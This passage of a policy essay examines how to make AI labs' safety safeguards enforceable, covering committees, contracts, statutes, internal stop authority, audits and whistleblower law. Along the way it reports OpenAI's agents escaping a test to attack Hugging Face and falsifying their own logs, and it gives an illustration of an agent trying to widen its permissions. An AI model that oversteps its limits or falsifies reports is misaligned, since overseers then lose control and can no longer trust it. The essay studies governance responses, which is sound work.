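| Stop authority | No. The committee oversees and receives reports | Yes for releases; uncertain for training and internal use |
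| Independence | Mostly in name. The company picks the auditor and the committee | Partly. The chair is separate, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |
| Outside detection and remedy | No | Good on remedy, weak on detection |
| Entrenchment | No | Mostly. Ending the agreement needs the state's consent, but some changes need only notice |

OpenAI's conditions compare very favorably, yet they were in force throughout the events of May to July 2026. The committee had the power to demand a halt to a dangerous release, but as far as anyone outside knows, it may not have been told about the agents. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had informed the committee of its earlier containment failures. The attorneys general had no better means of knowing. The memorandum entitles California to quarterly meetings with senior managers and to timely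 information about operations, but no clause specifically requires OpenAI to report that it has lost control of a test.

The staffing problem is easier to solve, at least formally. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what support the Foundation reasonably needs, the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide, so the board could demand full-time investigators for the committee now. But most of the board's members are also directors of the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the number who are not rose from one to two, out of 11, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September. His appointment met a condition of the agreement about six weeks before the deadline.

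The entrenchment also has weak points. The memorandum provides that the committee "will continue to have" its authority to halt releases, but OpenAI may make "material changes" to that authority after notifying the attorney general. A court would have to decide when a change became a removal. The committee's approval right comes from a contract between the company and the Foundation, whose boards overlap, and OpenAI only has to send California any important amendments promptly. The state gets at least 21 days' notice of a change to the company's mission or control, which gives it a chance to go to court but no power to veto the change. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive.

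It is uncertain how determined the enforcers are. After the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" (quoted by Not For Private Gain). A year later, Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California's November lawsuit relies on general state law, so the agreement itself has not yet been publicly tested in court.

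### Five ways to bind a lab

Several legal instruments could make a lab's safety committee hard to ignore. The table gives the usual position in American law, though particular statutes and contracts vary.

| Instrument | Who can sue | What a court can order | How fast | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | An attorney general or agency; others only if the statute allows it | Fines, and injunctions where the law provides for them | Slow to pass; then days or weeks for an emergency order | The legislature; Congress can override a state |
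| Licence condition | The agency usually acts first, and the lab can challenge it | Uphold the agency's suspension or set it aside | Days, if the law allows emergency suspension | The agency, within limits set by statute |
| Court order, including a settlement that a judge has adopted | The parties to the case | Compliance, with penalties for contempt | Days or weeks once the order exists | The judge, normally after a significant change in circumstances |
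| Charter provision | Shareholders or directors; the attorney general for a charity | Block or cancel a decision | Weeks or months | Directors and shareholders, unless another body has a veto |
| Contract with a named beneficiary | The parties and the beneficiary | Damages, or an order to perform | Days or weeks for an emergency order; often years for a final one | The parties, unless the contract requires the beneficiary's consent |

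A settlement that a judge has adopted as an order is much stronger than one the parties have only signed. If a company breaks the order, its opponent can go straight back to the judge and ask for contempt penalties. California's memorandum with OpenAI is a signed agreement, so the state would first have to prove a breach and win an order, and could seek contempt penalties only if OpenAI then disobeyed. California could obtain such an order through the lawsuit over Hugging Face, if it wins or OpenAI settles.

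Suspending a licence is the quickest and most severe sanction available to an enforcer because the lab cannot operate without one. Federal agencies must normally warn a licence holder and give it a chance to comply before suspending its licence, but they can skip this step when public safety requires it. No American law requires a licence for frontier training runs, so this option would need a new statute and an agency able to judge the cases.

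Charter provisions are good at protecting an officeholder's position. A charter can provide that only a certain body may appoint or dismiss the safety committee, and a court can cancel a dismissal that breaks this rule. Delaware's business court is used to quickly deciding disputes about who controls a company. But, as with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the people who can sue are mostly shareholders and directors, who may themselves want the model released.

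A contract can give the right to enforce a safeguard to an outsider with no shares. For example, a lab could agree with its evaluator that no one may restart a halted training run without the evaluator's approval, and the contract could name a university as the beneficiary. The university could then sue if the lab and the evaluator quietly agreed to ignore the clause. But under the general American rule, the two parties can change the beneficiary's rights until it has relied on them, sued or accepted them at the parties' request, unless the contract forbids such changes.

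A contract cannot easily impose a penalty large enough to change a lab's incentives in a race. American courts refuse to enforce a sum that the parties set purely as a punishment. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, and a beneficiary such as a university loses almost nothing when a lab restarts a training run. The beneficiary would have to rely on a judge's discretion to order the lab to perform the contract.

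The instruments work better together, and OpenAI's conditions already combine three. A charter provision requires the company's directors to disregard investors' interests on safety, a contract gives the committee its approval right, and the memorandum lets a public official defend both. The most valuable improvements would be a duty to report containment failures to that official and a court order backing all three instruments.

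### Enforced self-regulation

Scholars of regulation call this mixture of company rules and public enforcement "enforced self-regulation." The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed the idea in 1982 and developed it with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*.

Under the scheme, the government requires each company to write rules suited to its own operations. Outside groups can comment on the rules before a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company then pays for an internal compliance group to inspect its work. If managers overrule the group, its director must report this to the agency, and failing to do so is an offence. The agency audits the compliance group and can prosecute the company for breaking the rules it wrote.

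Almost every piece of an enforceable safeguard exists somewhere in AI governance, but no single arrangement combines them. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, but no one has to approve those frameworks first. The accord creates internal teams, but those teams have no agency to report to if managers ignore their findings. California and Delaware examined and negotiated OpenAI's terms, and California can go to court to enforce them, but they apply to only one company, which happened to need the states' cooperation.

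Braithwaite saw several weaknesses in his own proposal. Companies would draft rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, compliance staff could never be wholly independent of their employer, and checking a separate rulebook for every company would be expensive for the government. The last problem is small for frontier AI because an agency would have to read the rules of only a handful of American companies, not thousands of factories. Evasive drafting is a worse problem than in Braithwaite's usual examples. An official can compare a mine's safety rules with those of a hundred similar mines, but the few people who can tell whether an AI lab's rules are adequate often work for a lab.

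Under this scheme, the third pathway is mostly a form of regulation. A safeguard whose rules a public body approves and enforces is regulation, even if the company drafted every word and its own employee gives the order to stop. It differs from product regulation in where it applies and who writes the detail. The main exception is a contract with a private beneficiary. The state's only role there is to provide a court, and it has no say over the content, so the contract is better described as private ordering that the company cannot drop alone. This exception is limited because a lab has to volunteer for it and careless labs are the least likely to do so, which means that applying the safeguard to all labs requires a statute.

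### When the enforcer is the problem

Anyone with the power to make a lab keep a safeguard may also be able to force it to drop one. The clearest example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government uses to keep suppliers that an adversary might exploit out of military systems.

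Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions, finding it likely that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case, giving more weight to the military's control over its own purchasing during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. Both rulings were preliminary, but they showed that a court can restrain an official who uses a legal power as a punishment and may defer when the official invokes national security.

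The government was acting as a customer in that dispute, and the military is entitled to choose its suppliers, so the objection is to what the government did beyond taking its business elsewhere. A safety regulator with a broad power to suspend a lab's licence would have similar leverage, and could use it to demand favours unrelated to safety. Even friendly negotiations tend to produce unrelated terms. The first term listed in California's agreement with OpenAI, for example, is that the company will keep its headquarters in the state.

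Vague arrangements are worse in this respect than strict ones. The accord contains no penalties, but the officials who run the government's AI task force have warned labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting that adopted its charter. A lab therefore cannot know what would satisfy these officials or what they might do if it failed, and it has seen what happened to Anthropic.

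A legislature could limit an enforcer's power in several ways. The most useful is to let the enforcer order a lab to halt or to restore a safeguard, but never to release a model or remove a restriction. The law could also require each order to cite a written duty and evidence of a breach, and to expire within days unless a judge extends it. Publishing the orders, with technical secrets removed, would make favouritism easier to see. If a second body could also enforce the duty, it could act when an official was lenient towards a political ally.

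The instruments differ in how open they are to abuse. A licence is the most open because losing it closes the business, and an emergency suspension can do its damage before any judge reviews it. A statute that makes the official go to court first gives the lab a hearing but delays the stop. A private beneficiary has hardly any power to coerce, since it can ask only for what the contract promises and controls neither the lab's exports nor its government sales. None of these designs would prevent a president from using procurement or trade law against a lab that refused to drop a safeguard. If a statute required the safeguard, however, the lab could answer that dropping it would be illegal, which is a stronger position than Anthropic had when it defended its own terms of use.

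## Authority inside the lab to stop a decision

A court or a contract can protect someone in a lab who objects to a decision, but the protection achieves little if managers may lawfully ignore the objection. Companies use similar language for internal powers that have very different effects when the chief executive disagrees.

| Power | What happens if the chief executive disagrees | Example |
|---|---|---|
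| Advise | The decision goes ahead | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Delay | The decision waits until a deadline passes or someone meets a condition | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, under its 2024 powers |
| Veto | A proposal that needs the holder's consent fails | Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, for some decisions to proceed |
| Stop | Work already under way ends | OpenAI's board, by reversing the chief executive |

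The last two are easy to confuse. A veto works only when someone asks for consent, and much of the danger in a lab comes from work that has already been approved. A committee with a veto over releases could not have used it to stop OpenAI's agents while they were attacking Hugging Face, because no release was awaiting approval.

### Who holds these powers

OpenAI publishes the most detail. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse leadership's decisions if it learns of them.

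When OpenAI (2024) announced its board's safety committee, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Altman left the committee later that year. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* then gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The 2025 agreement with California also refers to halting releases. Even so, according to Fortune (2025), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told reporters that it could "request delays", which is a weaker power than ordering them.

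At Anthropic, the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions about capabilities and safeguards together. Under the current version, the officer has the final say on the risk analysis, which gives the officer more power over its findings than over whether a model launches. In 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A chief executive would find it hard to ignore someone that senior, but Kaplan also helped run the research that the officer is supposed to check.

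Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold, the response plan goes to internal councils for approval. The plan may pause release or further development. The framework names the councils but no individuals, and does not explain what happens if the chief executive disagrees with them.

Labs sometimes pause development or delay a release over safety concerns. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some development for two weeks after finding that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which it had committed to pause under its own framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first such pause over safety. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the head of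 safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026)).

Neither report identifies who made the decision. The safety staff may have had the authority to stop the work, or they may have persuaded someone who did, and the two cases will look different only when persuasion fails.

### The test in "Who Can Say No?"

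Rosenbacke and colleagues want every lab to answer three questions in public. Who inside the lab can stop a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the lab checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? For the third question, they propose that labs publish how long each new system took to build, how long an independent team needed to review it, and a rule stating which checks must be complete before the next step.

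The paper sets a minimum standard for answers to all three questions, because a communications department could otherwise answer them fluently without committing the company to anything. Each answer must name a person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop that the lab has used or tested under independent observation. A lab that has never stopped anything may meet the last requirement by admitting it.

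OpenAI's safety committee does fairly well on this test for releases. It has a named chair and a starting date, and it has formally requested delays twice, as Kolter described in testimony. For training runs and internal use, there is no public count or example of the committee stopping anything. OpenAI could have tested a stop through drills, but the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gave safety drills a lower priority, on the grounds that continuous attacks by the company's own testers were a more durable approach. Those attacks test the model and its safeguards, but not whether a person can halt a run outside working hours.

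The paper's main tool is a decision record, which the lab opens before it acts. The record has five parts:

1. who supplied the evidence
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
3. who decided
4. whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision
5. what happened afterwards

An outside supervisor reads the full record. The public gets a summary that leaves out the challengers' names so that junior staff can object safely. If a manager overrides a warning, that manager's name goes on the record. After a serious failure, reviewers judge how the manager made the decision rather than how it turned out, so a manager can defend a careful decision that went badly, but not ignoring a warning without a written reason.

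AI agents need a separate entry because an agent keeps acting on an instruction long after the person who gave it has turned to other work. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent would not write its own log, since OpenAI's agents falsified theirs.

OpenAI has moved some way towards such records. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits it to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is training by reward, through which agents learn to pursue goals.) These records would contain the company's case for going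 ahead, but neither document commits OpenAI to recording who objected, which is the information a manager would most want to omit.

Three of the paper's writers disclose that they have a stake in the idea because they work on decision-review tools. They also concede that the theory they cite doesn't show their measures would work. But keeping the record takes few resources, and a lab could start without waiting for its rivals.

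### Officer, committee and auditor

Someone who can stop work within an hour is rarely the right person to judge, months later, whether the stop was wise. Large companies usually divide these jobs, and a lab could do the same. A safety officer would make the urgent decisions. A board committee would hear appeals, set the rules and protect the officer. Internal audit would check afterwards that everyone had followed the rules.

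*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the third job, internal audit. Internal auditors may be company employees, but they report directly to the board and should be able to see any record or interview anyone. At a lab, they could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or how people make decisions.

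Audits of decision-making cost the least, and their findings stay valid longest because committees change more slowly than models. But they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, yet it left a known software flaw unpatched. Similarly, an auditor who read only OpenAI's policies in June 2026 would have learned how much the company valued monitoring, but checking the systems could have revealed that the monitors for its models' reasoning were not running on the cyber evaluations.

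Audits are too slow to replace the authority to stop a decision. Gomez and co-authors estimate that major model releases come roughly 110 days apart, so a yearly audit would miss two or three releases between visits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Continuous automated checks are faster, but someone has to audit the software that performs them.

The paper favours employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs, so that the most sensitive material can stay with employees. Auditors recruited from the safety team may end up judging controls they recently designed, though a waiting period would help. Auditors also should not approve launches, since they would later audit their own approvals. The paper leaves the exact split between auditors, safety teams and the board to future research.

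### Medicines, personal data and banks

EU law gives one employee of a drug company more power over a product than any safety officer at an AI lab is known to have. A manufacturer must have at least one "qualified person", who certifies that each batch meets the law and the medicine's approved specification. If the qualified person refuses to sign, the company cannot sell the batch, even if the sales director objects. The company must also tell the regulator immediately if it replaces this person unexpectedly, which makes a quiet dismissal harder.

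There is little direct evidence of how much harm the role prevents, partly because every EU manufacturer must have a qualified person, which leaves no comparison group. Its limits are clearer from the case of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. In 2018 regulators recalled many batches after finding a probable carcinogen in them. The impurity came from a process change that a Chinese supplier made in 2012. Qualified persons had certified affected batches for years because the specifications did not require a test for the impurity. A lab can copy the rule that nothing proceeds without a signature, but it has no approved specification for a safe model. Its officer would therefore need a broader right to refuse to sign when the tests themselves look inadequate.

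The data protection officer has the opposite combination, with strong protection and no veto. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, this officer advises the company on its use of personal data and monitors its compliance. The company may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it, but it can still dismiss them for another stated reason, such as a reorganisation. German law is stricter and requires a serious cause. The German company Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018, citing a restructuring, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. The court ruled in 2022 that a country may give this extra protection as long as the protection does not keep an unqualified officer in place. A lab's safety officer would need the stricter German-style protection, because labs reorganise often.

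Legal protection does not guarantee that a data protection officer has time or influence. In a coordinated review published in January 2024, European data protection authorities analysed more than 17,000 replies, mostly from officers and their organisations. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and received no instructions on how to do their work. But the authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, conflicting jobs or no regular access to top management. In 2020, Belgium's regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments, which meant checking decisions the officer had helped make.

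Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, holds the people who approve decisions personally accountable. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing who answers for what. When the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018 that left many customers unable to use their accounts.

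The same authority's 2020 evaluation found that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey measured opinions. Penalties against individuals have been rare, which could mean either that managers became more careful or that cases are hard to prove. The easiest part for a lab to borrow is the map of who is responsible for what. A manager who has signed a statement of responsibility cannot later claim that the decision was someone else's.

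### Two disputed cases at OpenAI

The first case is the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* reports that OpenAI's leaders closed the future attacker's account but did not follow their safety team's advice to notify the authorities. OpenAI says the account's activity did not meet its threshold for a referral to the police. Seven lawsuits followed, and no court has decided whether OpenAI was at fault.

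On that account the safety team could only advise. A veto would not have helped, because the team wanted the company to act, and a veto can only block action. The team would have needed the power to make the report itself, as a "nominated officer" can in a British bank. Employees who suspect money laundering tell this officer, who decides whether to inform the National Crime Agency and can be prosecuted for wrongly staying silent. Managers have no right to block the report.

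That system also encourages over-reporting. British firms file more than 800,000 such reports a year, many of them defensive. If a lab's officer faced prosecution for every missed warning, police might receive the private conversations of many people who were never going to hurt anyone. A power to report without a criminal penalty for honest mistakes would probably strike a better balance.

The second case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, began in August 2025, after the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT heavily. The complaint alleges that OpenAI cut testing of GPT-4o short to beat a competitor and that the model encouraged psychological dependency. OpenAI denies liability for the death. In 2024, responding to press reports about the GPT-4o launch, a spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful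 for staff.

If the allegation about testing is true, the dispute was about delay, and even a modest power to delay would have changed the launch date. A later launch might not have prevented the alleged harm, which developed over months of conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, but another week of testing would have helped only if the testers had looked for that problem. OpenAI formed its board safety committee about two weeks after GPT-4o came out, so the team could not have appealed to it before the launch.

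### An objection with a rival about to launch

Suppose a lab has built a coding agent and wants 2,000 of its engineers to start using it on Monday. In testing, the agent tried to widen its own permissions in 3 of 400 tasks. The safety officer wants ten more days to find out why. The chief executive wants to proceed, because a rival will launch a similar product the following week.

In this illustration, waiting costs the lab $30 million. The officer thinks there is a 3% chance that the agent will cause a serious incident, which would do $2 billion of damage in total. The lab would pay a quarter of that.

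The expected damage is 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million, which is more than the cost of waiting. The lab's share is only $15 million, which is less than that cost. A chief executive who considers only the lab's finances will therefore go ahead, even if they accept the officer's estimate. With these figures, waiting is better overall whenever the chance of an incident is above 1.5%, but it saves the lab money only when the chance is above 6%.

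| | The officer can only advise | The officer can stop, and a board committee can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | The officer sends a memo recommending a delay | The officer withholds approval, and the access system stays locked |
| Friday | The chief executive accepts the risk and orders the rollout | The chief executive appeals, and both sides put their reasons in the decision record |
| Monday | All 2,000 engineers start using the agent | The committee lets 50 engineers use it without network access, and orders more tests |
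| The next week | The rival launches. The officer can raise the matter at next month's board meeting | The rival launches. The committee has the new results and decides again |

The rival's launch gives the lab more to lose by waiting but doesn't change the chance that the agent does damage. The committee may reasonably consider that potential loss, and it might let the rollout go ahead. Its members would then be on record as having made that decision after seeing the officer's warning. OpenAI's committee would face a narrower question, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bars it from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety matters.

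The outcome in the second column depends largely on the locked access system. If engineers could switch the agent on without the officer's approval, the chief executive could simply ask them to do it. The example also assumes that the committee can meet over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. This would give the committee time to meet without letting one person block a project indefinitely.

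### Excessive caution, token officers and hidden decisions

An officer with a veto may become too cautious, because the public will blame the officer for an accident but nobody will notice if a useful product comes out late. In the example, an officer who thought only about blame would also object to a 0.5% risk, even though the expected damage would be $10 million and waiting would cost $30 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

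The risk of paralysis is real, but it is mainly a reason to let someone overrule the officer quickly and openly. Reviewers should also examine refusals as closely as approvals. The little evidence from labs does not suggest that paralysis has happened. By the time Kolter testified in 2026, OpenAI's committee had formally requested a delay only twice, though the company had released many models.

A more likely failure is an officer who has a title but no influence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders have had no good way to tell which account is right, because a team can remain on the organisation chart after losing its best people or its access to the chief executive.

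The number of cases an internal review handles is a poor measure of its influence. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses of AI had received more than 900 submissions by early 2025, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, but a review could approve every submission unchanged. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative figure. That number can also mislead, because engineers may fix problems before they seek approval from an officer they respect. An occasional drill, in which the officer halts a harmless job while an outsider times it, would at least show that the officer has the power to stop work.

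A veto also gives managers a reason to keep decisions away from whoever holds it. A rollout to 2,000 engineers can become an "extended test", or 40 separate rollouts to 50 engineers each, none large enough to need approval. One defence is to let the safety side decide which cases fall under the rules. When it is unclear whether a model is covered, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the decision to the Safety Advisory Group. Another defence is to prevent large computing jobs from starting without a record number from a register. Auditors could then compare the computing logs with the register and ask about any job that had no entry.

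Managers could still make a decision in conversation and write the record afterwards to fit it. Auditors could not detect this from the logs, so they would have to hear about it from someone who was in the room.

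## Legal protection for staff who report or refuse

An employee who sees managers make a bad decision may have good reason to keep quiet, because speaking up can mean losing their job and, at a frontier lab, shares worth a great deal of money. Their silence also weakens outside enforcement, because an attorney general cannot act on a breach that nobody has reported.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites research on other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. Those figures don't measure how much legal protection adds, and fraud differs from a near miss in a lab's test because it leaves missing money behind. Still, lab staff probably learn of problems even further ahead of outsiders than staff in other industries do. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw warning signs before the attack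 on Hugging Face, when no official knew anything about it.

Suppose a manager tells an engineer to restart a hacking test with its monitors switched off. The engineer could report this to the head of safety, report it to the attorney general, or refuse to restart the test. Telling the head of safety is the quickest way to reach someone who can stop the work, but the manager may have influence over that person. The attorney general is beyond the manager's influence but slower to act. Refusing takes effect at once, but the manager can ask another engineer to restart the test. A law can protect the engineer in one of these cases but not the other two.

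### Decisions that are dangerous but legal

Most whistleblower law for private companies protects people who report illegal conduct, such as false accounting. It may not protect an engineer who reports that a lab fails to monitor its internal tests, since no US statute specifically requires that monitoring. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind criticized this gap in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

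Federal law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a rule. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that most state laws, with New York's an exception, cover only reports of legal violations.

California's SB 53 narrows the gap indirectly. Large developers must now follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer that breaks a promise in its framework violates state law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports such a violation with reasonable cause. If the lab had promised in its framework to monitor every hacking test, the engineer could safely report that the monitors were off. If it had promised only "appropriate" monitoring, her position would be much weaker, and the state would also be more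 limited in what it could punish.

### California, the EU and the federal bill

SB 53 also has its own provisions for staff. The table compares these and California's general statute with EU law and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill.

| | California | EU | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | SB 53: employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. General law: all employees | Employees, contractors and their staff, volunteers and job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
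| What may they report? | SB 53: a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. General law: any violation of law | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom? | Government authorities, or someone in the company with power to act | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company with power to act |
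| May they refuse to take part? | Yes, if taking part would break the law | No general right | No |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees, plus damages under the general law | National law decides, but must offer interim relief and compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
| Status | In force | Due to cover the AI Act from August 2026 | Pending in August 2026 |

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk. General whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation, but not if she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group that SB 53 protects. Large developers must give covered staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who reports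 a problem through it monthly updates on the investigation.

EU law protects staff who report legal breaches, but not those who report dangers that break no law. This gap matters less than it would in the United States because the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. The bigger limit is location, since in January 2026 Kodama and Chen expected the protection to apply to staff whose contracts fall under EU law, which would exclude most engineers in San Francisco. Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice have also promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks. That promise covers more than the statute does, but an employee would find it harder to enforce in court.

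The federal bill would help most with dangers that no law forbids. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that employees would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. That is a long wait for a foreign engineer on an H-1B work visa, who generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Ganz and Koch want such employees to have temporary permission to stay.

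Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but object to one phrase. The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, whereas the law for federal employees protects reports of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues fear that whistleblowers would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. The bill's text reduces this problem somewhat, since it also protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting such a failure. But an engineer who has just discovered a danger may not know how the company will respond, and deleting the phrase would protect her if she reported it straight away.

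Outside evaluators are a more serious omission. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, but a researcher at an independent testing group is usually paid by the group, not the lab. If she reported that the lab had hidden bad results, the lab could cut off her access to its models, and the bill would probably not protect her. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a lab has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Congress has had to fix a similar problem before. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, it protected whistleblowers at listed companies, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary.

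The bill's sponsors tried a faster route in June 2026 by proposing nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The right to refuse

Employees who refuse an order have weaker legal protection than those who report a violation. California's general law covers an employee who refuses to take part in a violation, but a state appeal court held in 2019 that this applies only if the act was actually illegal. An engineer who refuses an order because she honestly but wrongly believes it violates SB 53 could therefore be fired and lose in court. Gitau and colleagues propose that the federal bill include a right to refuse that requires only a reasonable belief that the order was unlawful.

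Their amendment would still not cover an order that was dangerous but legal. American trucking law shows that Congress could go further. A driver who has asked the employer to fix a vehicle may refuse to operate it if its condition gives the driver a reasonable fear of serious injury to the public. Congress could give lab staff a similar right to refuse to run a test whose containment had failed. Courts would find it harder to decide what counts as a reasonable fear in AI than in trucking, because there is no agreed AI hazard comparable to faulty brakes.

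Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to copy the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull without punishment to stop the whole factory. This goes further than a right to refuse, because the work stops for everyone, so the manager cannot hand it to somebody else.

### Warnings that are part of the job

Lawyers use the term "duty speech" for what employees say as part of their normal work. Suppose a lab pays a tester to look for dangerous behaviour, and she reports that a new model sabotages code. Her manager shelves the report and later dismisses her. If she sues, the lab may argue that she was doing her job, not whistleblowing. That argument would give a salesperson who forwarded the report more protection than the tester who wrote it.

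Ganz and Koch want the law to expressly protect duty speech (reports that employees make as part of their jobs), without holding safety researchers to a higher standard than other staff. California's general whistleblower statute already does this. Neither SB 53's own provisions nor the federal bill mentions duty speech. But SB 53's provisions cover only people whose job is to deal with risk, so they would protect very little if a court excluded duty speech.

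Ganz and Koch also recommend copying a California rule under which a court presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. But a tester who files reports every week would always be within the 90 days, so her employer would have to justify any dismissal, even for poor work. Legislators could protect all of her reports but apply the presumption only to those she had formally marked as safety concerns.

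The presumption exists because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

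### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, its documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left without signing and put nearly $2 million at risk.

After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. In October 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns.

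The agreements changed mostly because of bad publicity, not the law. SB 53 now bars a frontier developer from using a contract to stop its risk staff from reporting to the authorities. It does not protect the right to criticise a developer in public, which Kokotajlo had refused to give up at OpenAI. Under the federal bill, a contract could not take away an employee's right to report. Gitau and colleagues want to go further and make it illegal to impose a clause that discourages reporting, as a securities rule already does for reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI's case supports their proposal, since a threat to cancel equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

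### The public warnings at Anthropic

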